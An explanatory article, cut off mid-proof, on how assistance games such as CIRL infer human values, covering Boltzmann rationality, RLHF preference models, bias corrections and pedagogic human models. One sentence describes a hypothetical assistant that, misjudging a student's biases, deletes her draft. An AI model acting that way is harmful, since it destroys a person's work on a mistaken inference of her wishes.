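# How assumptions about human rationality determine the values inferred in assistance games

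## How an assistance game infers values from behaviour

An assistance game is a mathematical model of a person and an AI system that work towards the same goal, which only the person knows. The AI system, called the assistant (or, in many papers, the robot), starts out uncertain about what the person values and revises its beliefs by watching what the person does. Its payoff is whatever the outcome is worth to the person. Researchers in AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems do what people actually want, study these games as an alternative to giving a machine a fixed objective, because objectives written by hand tend to leave out things their designers care about.

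Fern and colleagues published an early form of the idea in 2014, as a planning problem with a hidden goal, and treated the human as part of the environment. The best-known version, *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (CIRL) by Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), treats the human as a second player who makes her own decisions.

People's choices depend on their values, but also on habit, haste, ignorance and error. To infer a person's values from her choices, an assistant therefore needs a human model, which is an assumption about how people get from values to choices. Two assistants with different human models can observe the same person's behaviour and reach opposite conclusions about what she wants.

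### Rewards, policies and inverse reinforcement learning

Assistance games take their basic terms from the Markov decision process, the standard model of step-by-step decisions in AI. A state describes the situation at one moment in enough detail to determine how good it is and how likely each next state is. An action is something the decision-maker can do in a state. A reward function assigns a number to each pair of state and action, and a policy is a rule that gives an action, or a probability for each action, in every state. The value of a policy is its expected sum of rewards, with later rewards reduced by a discount factor γ.

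Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) reverses planning, which finds a good policy for a given reward function. Ng and Russell defined the task in 2000 as using measurements of an agent's behaviour over time to work out which reward function it is optimising. The inference relies mainly on the assumption that the agent is optimising something, perfectly or nearly so. Even then, many reward functions usually fit the same behaviour. Early algorithms chose one of them by a rule of thumb, while Bayesian versions of IRL assign a probability to each.

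Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) alone does not make a helpful assistant. A robot that watches someone's morning routine will learn that the person values coffee, but, as Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out, the robot should make coffee for the person rather than want coffee itself.

### The game itself

CIRL builds this in from the start. Formally the game is a tuple, a list of the parts that define it:

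$$M = \langle S,\ \{A^H, A^R\},\ T,\ \{\Theta, R\},\ P_0,\ \gamma \rangle$$

S is the set of states. A^H and A^R are the sets of actions available to the human and the assistant. T gives the probability of each next state once both have acted. Θ is the set of candidate reward parameters, and R is a reward function that depends on the true parameter θ in Θ. P₀ is a probability distribution over the starting state and θ, and γ is the discount factor.

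The game begins by drawing the starting state and θ from P₀. Both players know P₀, but only the human sees θ. At each step, both see the state, act, observe each other's action and receive the same reward, which is R evaluated at the true θ. The assistant therefore has a reason to learn about θ without being separately instructed to, and the human has a reason to help.

The assumption that the human knows θ is an idealisation. *The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit* (Chan, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2019) drops it and studies people who are still learning what they like, such as a child choosing between tea and coffee. On his podcast in 2021, the researcher Daniel Filan asked Hadfield-Menell how realistic the assumption was. Hadfield-Menell replied that it depends on what θ stands for. If θ is what a person would really want overall, it may well stay fixed, but its connection with behaviour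 could be extremely complicated. If θ is closer to how the person feels today, the usual assumptions about behaviour become more reasonable, but θ no longer stays fixed. Inferring θ depends far more on the human model in the first case.

### The update

Suppose the human takes action a in state s. The assistant holds a belief b, a probability for each θ in Θ, and revises it by Bayes' rule:

$$b_{\text{new}}(\theta)\ \propto\ b_{\text{old}}(\theta)\times \pi_H(a \mid s, \theta)$$

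The sign ∝ means "proportional to", so after the multiplication the assistant rescales the results to add up to 1. The factor π_H(a | s, θ), the human model, is the probability that a human with reward parameter θ would take action a in state s.

The values the assistant infers depend on a set of candidate rewards (Θ), a prior (the belief before any observation) and a human model. Hadfield-Menell (2021) groups these under the name "population model" in his doctoral dissertation, *The Principal-Agent Alignment Problem in Artificial Intelligence*. A candidate that starts with probability zero stays at zero whatever the human does, so the assistant can never learn a value that its designers left out of Θ. In the interview with Filan, Hadfield-Menell said that in practice this mistake is usually a missing feature. For example, a social network measures how much people engage with the site but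 not how much they regret it. A lopsided prior does less harm, because enough evidence can overcome it. For a product with many users, Hadfield-Menell would fit the prior to data, and for a worst-case safety analysis he would make the set of candidates as broad as possible.

Unlike the prior, the human model mostly describes behaviour that never happens. To interpret one choice, the assistant needs the probability of that choice under every candidate θ, including the false ones. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (Lazarski and Fernández Fisac, 2026) states formally that the change in belief depends on the human's entire policy, and that the observed action only selects an entry from it.

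Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that an assistant with nothing more to learn does best by acting as if the average θ under its belief b were the true one. Earlier in a game, an action may also be useful because of what the assistant learns from the human's response. In both cases, the assistant can act optimally knowing only the current state and b, provided the human follows her part of the optimal policy pair. The assistant's observations of the human therefore affect its decisions through b, which depends on the human model.

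### One slice of cake

A woman at a lunch counter chooses cake over salad. The assistant, which will order her next lunch, considers two things she might value, health and taste. If she values health, salad is worth 1 to her and cake 0. If she values taste, cake is worth 1 and salad 0. The assistant's prior probability that she values health is 0.7.

Suppose first that it uses Boltzmann rationality, a human model in which better options are exponentially more likely, with a rationality parameter β that sets how reliably she picks them. At β = 2 a woman who values health takes the cake with probability 1/(1 + e²), about 0.12, and a woman who values taste takes it with probability 0.88. The update multiplies each prior by the matching probability:

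- values health: 0.7 × 0.12 ≈ 0.083
- values taste: 0.3 × 0.88 ≈ 0.264

After rescaling, the assistant's probability that the person values health is 0.083 / (0.083 + 0.264), or about 0.24. Salad now has an expected worth of 0.24 and cake has 0.76, so the assistant orders cake.

Another designer might assume that she takes cake nine times in ten when it is in front of her, whatever she values. This model multiplies both priors by 0.9, a factor that the rescaling removes, so the belief in health stays at 0.70. A third designer might assume that she tends to pick what she values less, which fits a person who reliably gives in to things she will regret. Swapping the two Boltzmann probabilities gives a belief in health of about 0.95.

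| Human model | P(cake) if she values health | P(cake) if she values taste | Belief in health after one cake | Next order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boltzmann, β = 2 | 0.12 | 0.88 | 0.24 | cake |
| Takes cake she can see | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.70 | salad |
| Tends to pick what she values less | 0.88 | 0.12 | 0.95 | salad |

The woman, the menu, the candidate values and the prior are the same in every row.

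More lunches do not help. If she takes cake a second time, the belief in health falls to 0.04 under the Boltzmann model and rises to 0.99 under the contrary one, while the visible-cake assistant remains at 0.70. The prior enters the calculation once and the human model enters it with every observation, so further data wear down the influence of the prior and compound that of the human model. (Whether some richer set of observations could settle which model is right is a harder question, and the answer is mostly no.)

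One response is to make the assistant uncertain about the human model too. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) contains a game in which the hidden type covers both the person's "taste" and her degree of bounded rationality, meaning the noise in her choices. The assistant can then learn about both together. But the size of the noise and the model's other parameters are common knowledge in that game, so it still relies on an assumption about how she chooses, built into those parameters.

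### Assumed and computed human models

The simpler of the two ways to get a human model is to fix it in advance, as classical IRL does. Classical IRL assumes that the human acts to collect as much reward as she can from the task itself, as if no robot were there, which Hadfield-Menell and colleagues call "demonstration by expert". Boltzmann rationality is a noisy version of this assumption. Once the model is fixed, the human is in effect part of the environment, and the assistant only has to find a best response, the policy that collects the most reward given how she behaves.

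Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025), in *AssistanceZero*, used this reduction to train an assistant that helps people build houses in Minecraft, with more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals. They first compared training algorithms using a fixed human model based on imitation learning, which copies examples of behaviour. They then compared human models, and those that combined imitation with a search through possible future moves produced the most helpful assistants. They chose the human model carefully because earlier work used models based on planning or reinforcement learning, which can differ significantly from how people behave.

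The other way is to compute the human model from the game. CIRL has an optimal policy pair, the human and assistant policies that together earn the most expected reward, and a designer can use the human's policy as the human model. The 2016 paper assumed that this human knows θ exactly, shares the assistant's prior, sees everything the assistant does, and considers what the assistant will infer from her choices. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues rejected the expert-demonstration assumption because such a human would often do better by violating it.

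"Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning" gives the example of a small factory where a human makes two items, in any mix of paperclips and staples, and then a robot makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. A paperclip is worth θ, which is between 0 and 1, and a staple is worth 1 − θ. If θ = 0.49, staples are slightly better, so an expert who ignores the robot makes two of them, worth 1.02. A robot that assumes the human acts this way infers that she prefers staples and makes 90 more, for a total of 46.92. If she makes one of each instead, she gives up 0.02 on her own turn, but the robot makes 50 of each, for a total of 51. With this robot, one of each is her best choice whenever θ is between 41/92 and 51/92, whereas an expert who ignores the robot would make that choice only when θ is exactly 0.5. So for every other θ in that range, the robot's assumption that she ignores it gives her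 a reason to act differently.

They also tested the idea in simulation. A simulated human steered through a grid while a robot running IRL watched, and then the robot took over. Across 500 randomly drawn reward parameters, the robot did better on every measure when the human chose her route partly to inform it. Hadfield-Menell's dissertation reports the average regret, which is the value lost compared with the best policy for the true reward. When the reward had three features, regret was 11.3 after expert demonstrations and 0.2 after informative ones. With ten features, it was 16.1 and 4.3. Because the humans were simulated, the experiment shows how much a person could gain by teaching the robot but gives no evidence that people do so. The researchers still expected experienced users to move towards teaching.

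Computing the human's half also replaces one assumption about people with another, that real people will play it. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledged that their reduction treats both players as if someone could program them with a set policy, which they called "clearly infeasible in reality". The dissertation adds that game theory does not predict human behaviour perfectly, which understates the problem. When Filan asked how one should think about equilibrium analysis in these games, Hadfield-Menell answered "Carefully". He did think people sometimes adapt to the systems they use, and gave the example of users who avoid clicking on something because they know the recommender will show them more of it.

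A game can also have more than one stable pair of strategies, where neither player gains by changing alone. Suppose the assistant at the lunch counter orders the woman's next ten lunches. If she picks what she likes and the assistant copies her, they collect 11. If she always picks what she likes less and the assistant always orders the opposite, they collect 10, because she has one bad lunch, but this pair is stable too. The contrary human model from the table is right for an assistant in this second arrangement. If that assistant meets a woman who picks what she likes, it gets all ten lunches wrong. Hadfield-Menell notes that in some CIRL games, even optimal pairs can give the same behaviour opposite meanings.

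*Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) presents learning algorithms for both players in repeated play. In the long run, they earn at least 1 − 1/e, about 63 per cent, of what the best fixed pair of strategies would have earned. The paper also proves that no efficient algorithm can guarantee a larger share unless a standard conjecture in complexity theory is false. The assistant can use any learner that adapts fast enough. The human's task is much more demanding, because in each round she has to work out a joint plan from her whole history of preferences and then play her half of it.

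## Boltzmann rationality and what it counts as a mistake

The lunch-counter assistant that ordered cake used Boltzmann rationality, the usual human model in work on learning rewards from people. Its full formula is:

$$P(a \mid s, \theta) = \frac{\exp(\beta\, Q_\theta(s,a))}{\sum_b \exp(\beta\, Q_\theta(s,b))}$$

Q_θ(s, a) is the value of taking action a in state s for a person with reward parameter θ, including the reward she can expect afterwards. The sum runs over every action b open to her and makes the probabilities add up to 1. Dividing the probabilities of two actions gives a simpler form:

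$$\frac{P(a)}{P(b)} = \exp\big(\beta\,[Q_\theta(s,a) - Q_\theta(s,b)]\big)$$

The odds of choosing one option over another depend only on β and the gap in value between them. With two options and β = 1, a person picks the better one 73 per cent of the time if the gap is 1, 95 per cent if it is 3 and 99.3 per cent if it is 5.

If β is 0, every action is equally likely whatever she values, so the assistant learns nothing about her values by watching her. As β grows, she becomes more likely to choose the best action, and in the limit she never errs. Researchers normally keep β at zero or above. A β of −2 would give the contrary human model from the lunch counter example, in which the woman tends to pick what she values less.

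### From choice theory to ratings of model outputs

*LESS is More* (Bobu, Scobee and colleagues, 2020) traces the formula to an axiom that the psychologist R. Duncan Luce proposed in 1959. The axiom states that the odds of choosing one option over another do not depend on what else is on offer. It follows that each option can be assigned a positive number, its desirability, and that a person picks an option with probability equal to its share of the total desirability. If desirability is the exponential of reward, this gives the formula above with β = 1. The name Boltzmann comes from physics, where the same expression gives the probability of a physical state from its energy, which is why researchers often call β the inverse temperature.

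According to *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues, 2022), several groups with different motives replaced the optimal demonstrators of early IRL with the Boltzmann formula at about the same time. Ziebart and colleagues arrived at the formula in 2008 by applying the principle of maximum entropy to IRL. The principle selects the most spread-out probability distribution that fits what an observer knows about a person's behaviour, so that she assumes as little as possible beyond that.

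*Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (Jeon, Milli and Dragan, 2020) gives a version of this argument for a person who settles for good enough. Suppose her expected reward falls short of the best possible by ε. The Boltzmann distribution has the maximum entropy of all distributions over her choices with that shortfall, and each ε corresponds to exactly one β. In the lunch example, if the two lunches differ in reward by 1, a woman with β = 2 loses about 0.12 per lunch on average. For a woman who loses only 0.01, β is about 4.6.

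Jeon, Milli and Dragan conclude that the formula adds no further assumption about how the human chooses. This is right if the observer knows only the size of a person's errors. If the observer also knows that people tend to underestimate how long work takes, the maximum-entropy distribution that fits both facts is different. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) mentions another justification for the formula, in which a person must spend energy to find out which option is best and stops before she is certain.

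The formula's widest use today is in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a method for training language models on people's judgements of their outputs. Evaluators see two outputs, A and B, and pick the better one. A second model, the reward model, gives each output a score r, and the human model links scores to picks:

$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \frac{1}{1 + \exp(-\beta\,[r(A) - r(B)])}$$

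This is the Boltzmann formula for two options, which statisticians call the Bradley–Terry model. Training adjusts the scores to make the evaluators' choices as probable as possible. Engineers then train the language model to produce outputs with high scores. Most of this work leaves out β, which is the same as setting it to 1.

### What the formula assumes about people

Boltzmann rationality treats mistakes as random. The person knows her options and what each is worth to her, but sometimes picks a worse one. The model leaves out mistakes caused by false beliefs or habits.

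The model also treats serious errors as rare. At β = 1, someone who rates one option 10 points above another picks the worse one about once in 22,000 choices. Suppose an evaluator comparing two medical answers presses the wrong button and so selects the dangerous one. That press has a probability of 0.000045 under a candidate reward that scores the dangerous answer 10 points lower, and 0.5 under a candidate that scores the answers equally. The mistake therefore shifts the odds between the candidates by a factor of about 11,000, in favour of the one that scores them equally. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) describes an alternative from 2017, in which Christiano and colleagues assumed a fixed chance of error whatever the question. If evaluators press a random button one time in ten, the mistaken press has a probability of at least 0.05 under either candidate,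 and shifts the odds by a factor of at most 10.

When β is positive, the model makes one option more probable than another exactly when its value is higher, so it cannot describe a person who usually picks the worse of two options. If a man smokes every evening when he could do something else, an assistant using this model must conclude that he prefers smoking, and it becomes more certain with each further evening.

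### The scale of reward

If every reward doubles and β halves, their product stays the same, and so does every probability. A woman with β = 2 who values cake 1 point above salad picks cake 88 per cent of the time, as does a woman with β = 1 who values it 2 points above salad. The assistant can recover only β times the reward, however many lunches it watches.

For one person and one kind of choice, the scale of the inferred rewards hardly matters, since doubling all her rewards changes neither her best action nor her best gamble. It matters when an assistant weighs one person's rewards against another's. Suppose Ana and Ben share an office, and an assistant controls the heating. Ana picks warm over cool 88 per cent of the time, and Ben picks cool over warm 73 per cent of the time. If both have β = 1, the gap between Ana's rewards for warm and cool is 2 and Ben's gap is 1, so warm gives the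 larger total reward. If Ana is a more careful chooser, with β = 4, and Ben's β is still 1, her gap is 0.5 and cool gives the larger total. Their choices are identical in both cases. A reward model that pools many evaluators under one β implicitly makes this kind of assumption, because it treats a consistent evaluator as one with strong preferences.

Risk raises the same difficulty when some of the stakes are not inferred from the person's choices. Suppose a new dish carries a 1 per cent chance of an allergic reaction and the designer has set the penalty for a reaction at 100 points, so the expected penalty is 1. Depending on β, an assistant could infer from the same record of lunches a gap of 2 in favour of the new dish, and order it, or a gap of only 0.5, and not order it.

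*Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Villin, Freihaut et al., 2026) analyses the effect of a wrong β when the rest of the model is right. In its setting, a learner chooses the environments in which an expert demonstrates a task. If the expert's inverse temperature is η_E and the learner assumes η, the learner recovers the true reward multiplied by η_E/η. For mismatches that are not too large, the paper bounds the resulting loss by a quantity proportional to (η_E/η − 1)², and more demonstrations do not reduce this loss. The squared factor is 0.01 if the expert is 10 per cent more consistent than the learner assumes, and 0.25 if the expert is 50 per cent more consistent.

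The loss arises only because Villin and colleagues score a policy on its reward plus a bonus for randomness, and the size of the bonus fixes the reward's scale. An assistant that always took the best action would lose nothing from the rescaling. The result is reassuring about β, but it covers only an expert whose mistakes are random in the way the formula describes.

β can hide inside the reward only if the assistant's candidate values include the rescaled ones. At the lunch counter they do not: the woman values either health or taste, and her preferred meal is worth exactly 1. With a fixed list like this, β sets how far each choice moves the assistant's belief. At β = 2 one cake was enough to change the assistant's order. At β = 0.5 the belief that she values health falls only from 0.7 to 0.59, and the assistant still orders salad. The order changes at a β of about 0.85.

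Ghosal and colleagues prove that if a person never errs, her true reward stays among the best-fitting candidates for every β, and that if she makes a mistake, the probability of that mistake under her true reward falls exponentially as the assumed β rises. An assistant that assumes too high a β therefore treats her mistakes as strong evidence of what she values, while one that assumes too low a β is only slow to settle on a reward. Their experiments found the same asymmetry.

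To set β, experimenters ask a person to act on a known reward function, fit β to her behavior, and use that value in tasks where her reward is unknown. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* notes that the data do not determine β without a known reward. The calibration method assumes she is as careful when pursuing an assigned goal as when pursuing her own.

### The student who misses the deadline

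*On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra and colleagues, 2019) describes a graduate student who starts a paper a month before the deadline, expects it to take two weeks, and misses the deadline. Psychologists call this kind of underestimate the planning fallacy. Nobody who knows the student would conclude that she wanted to lose sleep and miss the deadline.

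An assistant with a Boltzmann model might well conclude that a researcher who usually finishes late prefers to. Suppose that a paper takes her five weeks and that she can start either four or six weeks before the deadline, which makes her a week late or a week early. She starts four weeks ahead for nine papers out of ten. From these 9 to 1 odds, the assistant infers that β times the reward gap between finishing late and finishing early is ln 9, or about 2.2, in favour of finishing late. Lowering β only makes the inferred gap larger. No positive β can produce nine late papers in ten from a person who would rather be early.

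She may have wanted to finish earlier than she did and underestimated the work, or wanted to finish even later and overestimated it. As Shah and colleagues point out, assuming noisy rationality gives no way to choose between these explanations. The formula includes the value of each start date but not her belief about how long a paper takes. Someone who knows that people usually underestimate how long work takes can correct for it, but her start dates don't provide that knowledge.

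Replacing the Boltzmann model with a model of a specific bias is no safer if the person doesn't have that bias. Shah and colleagues consider hyperbolic discounting, in which people give too much weight to near-term rewards. An assistant that wrongly assumed the student had this bias might infer that she enjoys long nights of writing for their own sake, and delete her draft so that she could enjoy writing it again.

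The Boltzmann model fits the student's behaviour perfectly, which makes her case awkward. Some systematic errors do show that the model is wrong. Offered $100 in 30 days or $110 in 31 days, people typically choose the $110, but once the 30 days have passed they sometimes take $100 immediately over $110 the next day. If a person usually switched like this, their choices would contradict any model with ordinary exponential discounting, because such discounting ranks the same option higher on both dates. The student's choices contain no such inconsistency, so she appears to have a stable preference for missing deadlines.

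### Cake in two wrappers

Suppose the lunch counter sells salad, cake in a red wrapper and cake in a blue wrapper, and the woman likes all three equally. The Boltzmann formula gives each a probability of one third, so she takes cake two thirds of the time. An assistant that counts the two cakes as a single option sees her choose cake over salad at odds of 2 to 1. It wrongly infers that she prefers cake, with β times the gap between them equal to ln 2, or about 0.69.

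The assistant can also make the opposite mistake. Most people would probably decide between cake and salad before choosing a wrapper, so an indifferent person would take cake half the time. An assistant that counts three options expects an indifferent person to take cake two thirds of the time. When it sees only half, it infers that the person values salad more than cake by ln 2. The error comes from Luce's axiom, which keeps the odds between salad and the red-wrapped cake fixed when the blue-wrapped cake is added, so the blue one has to take probability from salad as well as from the red one.

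This problem is common in robotics because a robot arm can take a continuous range of routes, with many similar ones through open areas and few through tight corners. Bobu and colleagues tested whether people behave as the formula predicts when several options are similar. They recruited 80 people online and excluded 3 for failing an attention check. One group chose between two equally short routes around an obstacle, and 47.5 per cent went left. Another group of 37 had the same left route and three similar routes on the right. Based on the first group's preferences, the Boltzmann model predicts that 23 per cent of the second group would go left, but 41 per cent did.

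Their repair, which they call LESS (Limiting Errors due to Similar Selections), divides each option's exponentiated reward by a measure of how many similar options surround it:

$$p(\xi) \propto \frac{\exp(R(\xi))}{\int s(\xi, \xi')\, d\xi'}$$

Here ξ is a route, R is its reward, and s measures how alike two routes are in the features that the reward depends on. Three near-identical routes each count as a third of a route, so LESS predicts that 47.5 per cent will still go left. At the lunch counter, each wrapped cake would count as half an option, and the woman would take cake half the time. The 41 per cent differed significantly from the Boltzmann figure but not from the LESS figure. With 37 people, this does not show that LESS is exact, and the extra routes may have a small effect.

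Bobu and colleagues also found that inference was more accurate with LESS in simulation. But the fix requires someone to define what makes two options alike. In LESS, similarity depends on the features the designer chooses and on the width of the similarity measure, which an algorithm fits to the spread of available routes, not to people's choices. If wrapper colour is one of the features, the cakes count as different again.

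### Letting β vary

The plainest response to these cases is to allow more than one β. Ghosal and colleagues fit a separate value for each kind of feedback, since showing a robot how to do a task can be much harder than saying which of two attempts was better. Zandonati, Lozano-Pérez and Kaelbling (2025), in *Rational Inverse Reasoning*, divide a single demonstration instead. Their robot learns household tasks from one to three demonstrations by searching for the goal that makes the demonstrator's behaviour look most rational. The demonstrator first chooses a plan, meaning which objects to move and in what order, and then carries it out along a particular path:

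$$P(\text{plan}) \propto \exp(-\beta_{\text{plan}}\, F(\text{plan})), \qquad P(\text{path} \mid \text{plan}) \propto q(\text{path})\, \exp(-\beta_{\text{traj}}\, C(\text{path}))$$

C is the cost of a path, such as its length, and q is the probability that the robot's planner would propose that path for the plan. Paths that fail the task get probability zero. F is a cost for the whole plan, and it is low when many low-cost paths would carry the plan out. A person with a sensible plan and clumsy hands has a high β_plan and a low β_traj. With one β for both, an assistant would have to lower it to account for her shaky movements, and would then learn less from her choice of plan.

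If the two parameters are equal, the formulas reduce to a single Boltzmann choice among all paths. A plan then becomes more probable if it has many efficient paths, just as cake does if it comes in two wrappers. Bobu and colleagues treat this gain as an error, while Zandonati and colleagues keep it on purpose because they expect people to prefer plans that are easy to carry out. Both can be right, because spare paths protect a person against her own clumsiness and a second wrapper doesn't help her. Zandonati and colleagues' robot succeeded more often than systems without a model of rationality, by 34 percentage points after one demonstration and 28 after three, but this comparison does not isolate the effect of the second β.

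*Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (Horter, Markham et al., 2026) goes further and gives every comparison its own β. Its opening example is the Linda problem. Most people who read that Linda is outspoken and bright, studied philosophy and cared about social justice judge her more likely to be a feminist bank teller than a bank teller. She can't be, since every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. If evaluators commit this fallacy, a reward model with a single β learns that the fallacious answer is better.

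In their method, a language model acts as judge. It reads the question, the two answers and the evaluator's pick, and estimates the probability D that the pick reflects a cognitive bias. The comparison then gets

$$\beta = \frac{1}{1 + \exp(-k\,(t - D))}$$

where t is a threshold and k sets how sharply β falls around it. On the larger of their two datasets, k was 30 and t was 0.4. A comparison with D = 0.2 therefore gets a β above 0.99, and one with D = 0.6 gets a β below 0.01. With these settings the method comes close to keeping the comparisons that the judge rates as sound and throwing out the rest. It never reverses a comparison, because β cannot fall below zero.

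Horter and colleagues used two sets of multiple-choice questions that other researchers had built to provoke biases. BRU has 205 questions on eight biases, and CogBias has about 29,000 cases. They reduced each question to a pair of answers, the correct one and the one the bias would produce. They simulated evaluators who preferred the biased answer three times out of four, so no humans judged the pairs.

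On CogBias, a small language model trained with the varying β answered correctly 67.6 per cent of the time, up from 42.4 per cent before training. Versions trained with a fixed β fell to about 1.7 per cent because they had learned to give the answers the evaluators usually picked. Changing the fixed value between 0.1, 0.5, 0.9 and 1 made no difference, as expected if a fixed β mostly rescales the reward. On BRU, the varying β gave 49.2 per cent, compared with 9 to 10 per cent for fixed values, but its gain of 8.3 points over the untrained model was not statistically significant on 21 test questions.

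The gains on CogBias closely tracked the judge's accuracy. The method beat the fixed-β baseline by over 80 points on the 21 bias types where the judge was right more than 85 per cent of the time, but by at most one point on the four types where it was right less than 55 per cent of the time. Accuracy also depended on what the judge scored. On BRU, it was 9.4 per cent when the judge scored only whether the question invited bias, and 54.6 per cent when it scored the evaluator's actual pick. Assigning a low β to every tricky question discards the correct answers along with the wrong ones.

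The evaluators have no say in which of their judgements count as biased. The judge model decides this in each case, and Horter and colleagues used the datasets' answer keys to choose k and t and to measure success. On CogBias, they also used 20 labelled examples of each bias to detect where the judge's scores were reversed, and flipped them. They acknowledge a risk of paternalism, but reply that they reinterpret people's feedback only where long-running psychological experiments have shown that people choose less rationally. This reply works for the Linda problem, because probability theory settles which answer is correct. It works less well for loss aversion, which they list among the distortions in feedback, because a person may simply mind losing more than she enjoys winning.

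### The case for keeping it

The Boltzmann model is easy to compute with. If the reward is a weighted sum of known features and the options are fixed, the probability of the observed choices, as a function of the weights, has no local peaks below its maximum, so a simple search finds the best fit. More flexible models have so far been less accurate. When Shah and colleagues inferred rewards from a simulated demonstrator who made no mistakes, an exact planner with a small amount of softening achieved 98.1 per cent of the maximum reward, while neural networks that had to learn how the demonstrator plans achieved about 87 per cent.

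The formula also covers many kinds of evidence. Jeon, Milli and Dragan treat a demonstration as a choice among all possible routes, a comparison as a choice between two routes, and pressing an emergency stop as a choice of when to stop. Ghosal and colleagues instead apply the formula to each step of a demonstration, because a person cannot choose a whole route in advance when chance affects what happens next. An assistant can then combine all of these signals in one update.

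Some errors really are noise. People who compare two almost equally good answers pick inconsistently, tired evaluators misclick, and a hand on a joystick wobbles. The formula describes these errors well, particularly people's tendency to be less consistent when less is at stake. Ghosal and colleagues found that it also works reasonably well in other cases. When they fitted β to simulated people with systematic biases, and to real participants in a user study, the inferred rewards were better than those from a default β. With a low β, the assistant trusts the person less, which helps when her errors are erratic. But β doesn't represent the direction of her errors, so adjusting it doesn't help the student with the late papers.

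*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* accepts that the Boltzmann model is useful but argues for replacing it, partly because inferring people's values accurately requires richer models of their limits. The paper also argues that neither bare preferences nor a utility function can capture everything that motivates a person, an objection that would remain however much the noise term improved.

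## Pedagogic humans and assistants that expect to be taught

The person in the Boltzmann model does not know that anyone is learning from her. In an assistance game, a person often does better by choosing actions that show the assistant what she values, as the human in the paperclip factory did.

People change how they act when they are teaching, even without any theory of teaching. Someone cooking chicken for herself washes her hands quickly after touching the raw meat. If she is teaching a beginner, she takes her time over the washing to show that raw meat must not touch the other food. *Showing versus Doing* (Ho, Littman and colleagues, 2016), the source of this example, models the difference and tests the model on people. An assistant has to guess whether someone is doing a task or demonstrating it, and the guess changes what it learns about that person's values.

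### Four players

Ho and colleagues borrowed their model from research on how people teach concepts by example. Suppose a teacher wants to teach "even numbers" with three examples. A random draw from a finite list of even numbers, with repeats allowed, is as likely to give 2, 2, 2 as 2, 18, 202. But a learner who sees 2, 2, 2 will probably conclude that the concept is "the number 2". A good teacher picks examples that rule out the other concepts the learner might have in mind.

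Milli and Dragan (2019), in *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*, apply this reasoning to rewards, as a recursion with four players:

- The literal human pursues the task itself and gives no thought to what the assistant will infer.
- The literal assistant applies Bayes' rule with the literal human as its human model.
- The pedagogic human chooses actions that lead the literal assistant towards her true reward.
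- The pragmatic assistant applies Bayes' rule with the pedagogic human as its human model. (Milli and Dragan call it the pedagogic robot.)

Write H₀ and R₀ for the literal human and assistant, H₁ and R₁ for the pedagogic human and pragmatic assistant, d for a demonstration and r for a reward function. If all rewards are equally likely beforehand, the definitions are:

$$p_{H_0}(d \mid r) \propto e^{r(d)}, \quad p_{R_0}(r \mid d) \propto p_{H_0}(d \mid r), \quad p_{H_1}(d \mid r) \propto p_{R_0}(r \mid d), \quad p_{R_1}(r \mid d) \propto p_{H_1}(d \mid r)$$

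The first is the Boltzmann formula with β = 1. Each later formula takes the previous player's behavior as given, and the recursion can continue to a human who teaches the pragmatic assistant, and so on.

### Grass and pavement

In Milli and Dragan's example, an assistant watches a person walk to a destination and must work out whether walking on the grass is allowed. It already knows that walking on the pavement is allowed. Suppose that the grass and pavement routes are equally good, that nobody makes mistakes, and that the assistant starts with a probability of 1/2 that grass is allowed.

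The person takes the pavement. A literal human always does so if grass is forbidden, and does so half the time if it is allowed. The literal assistant's belief that grass is allowed therefore becomes

$$\frac{\tfrac12 \times \tfrac12}{\tfrac12 \times \tfrac12 + 1 \times \tfrac12} = \frac13$$

A pedagogic human who knows that grass is allowed would walk on it, because that raises the literal assistant's belief that grass is allowed to 1, while using the pavement lowers it to 1/3. She uses the pavement only when grass is forbidden, so a pragmatic assistant that sees her on the pavement lowers its belief that grass is allowed to 0.

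Both assistants saw the same walk, had the same prior and calculated correctly. They drew different conclusions because each assumed a different convention about how people choose a route. A pragmatic assistant treats the choice not to walk on the grass as a message.

The assistant's belief drops to 0 only if the teacher always picks the most informative route. Under the milder formula above, she picks each route in proportion to the belief it produces, so she takes the pavement a quarter of the time when grass is allowed. The pragmatic assistant's belief then falls only to 1/5. Two more rounds of the recursion lower it to 1/7 and then 1/9.

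Either assistant can be wrong about which kind of human it is observing. If a literal human takes the pavement past a lawn she is free to cross, the pragmatic assistant becomes permanently certain that grass is forbidden. If a pedagogic human takes the pavement because grass is forbidden, the literal assistant still assigns a probability of 1/3 to grass being allowed, which it could have ruled out.

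To put a price on these errors, suppose that the assistant can guess whether grass is allowed, for 1 point if it is right and 0 if it is wrong, or can stop and ask for a certain 0.8 points. After a walk on the pavement the literal assistant asks, because its best guess is right only two times in three. The pragmatic assistant never asks. Averaged over the two possible rules about the grass, the pairs earn:

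| | Literal assistant | Pragmatic assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Pedagogic human | 0.90 | 1.00 |
| Literal human | 0.85 | 0.75 |

### A ranking for every game with a shared payoff

Milli and Dragan prove that the order of these four numbers never changes. Let U(H, R) be the expected payoff when a human with policy H works with an assistant with policy R. In any game in which the two share a payoff,

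$$U(H_0, R_1) \ \le\ U(H_0, R_0) \ \le\ U(H_1, R_0) \ \le\ U(H_1, R_1)$$

The proof needs two definitions. An assistant's policy is a best response to a human policy if no other assistant policy earns more with that human. A human's policy is an improving response to an assistant if it earns at least as much with that assistant as her previous policy did. Milli and Dragan assume that each assistant in the recursion is a best response to the human at its own level, and that each new human policy is an improving response to the assistant one level down. Each inequality then takes one line:

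1. R₀ is a best response to H₀, so with H₀ it earns at least as much as R₁ does.
2. H₁ is an improving response to R₀, so with R₀ she earns at least as much as H₀ does.
3. R₁ is a best response to H₁, so with H₁ it earns at least as much as R₀ does.

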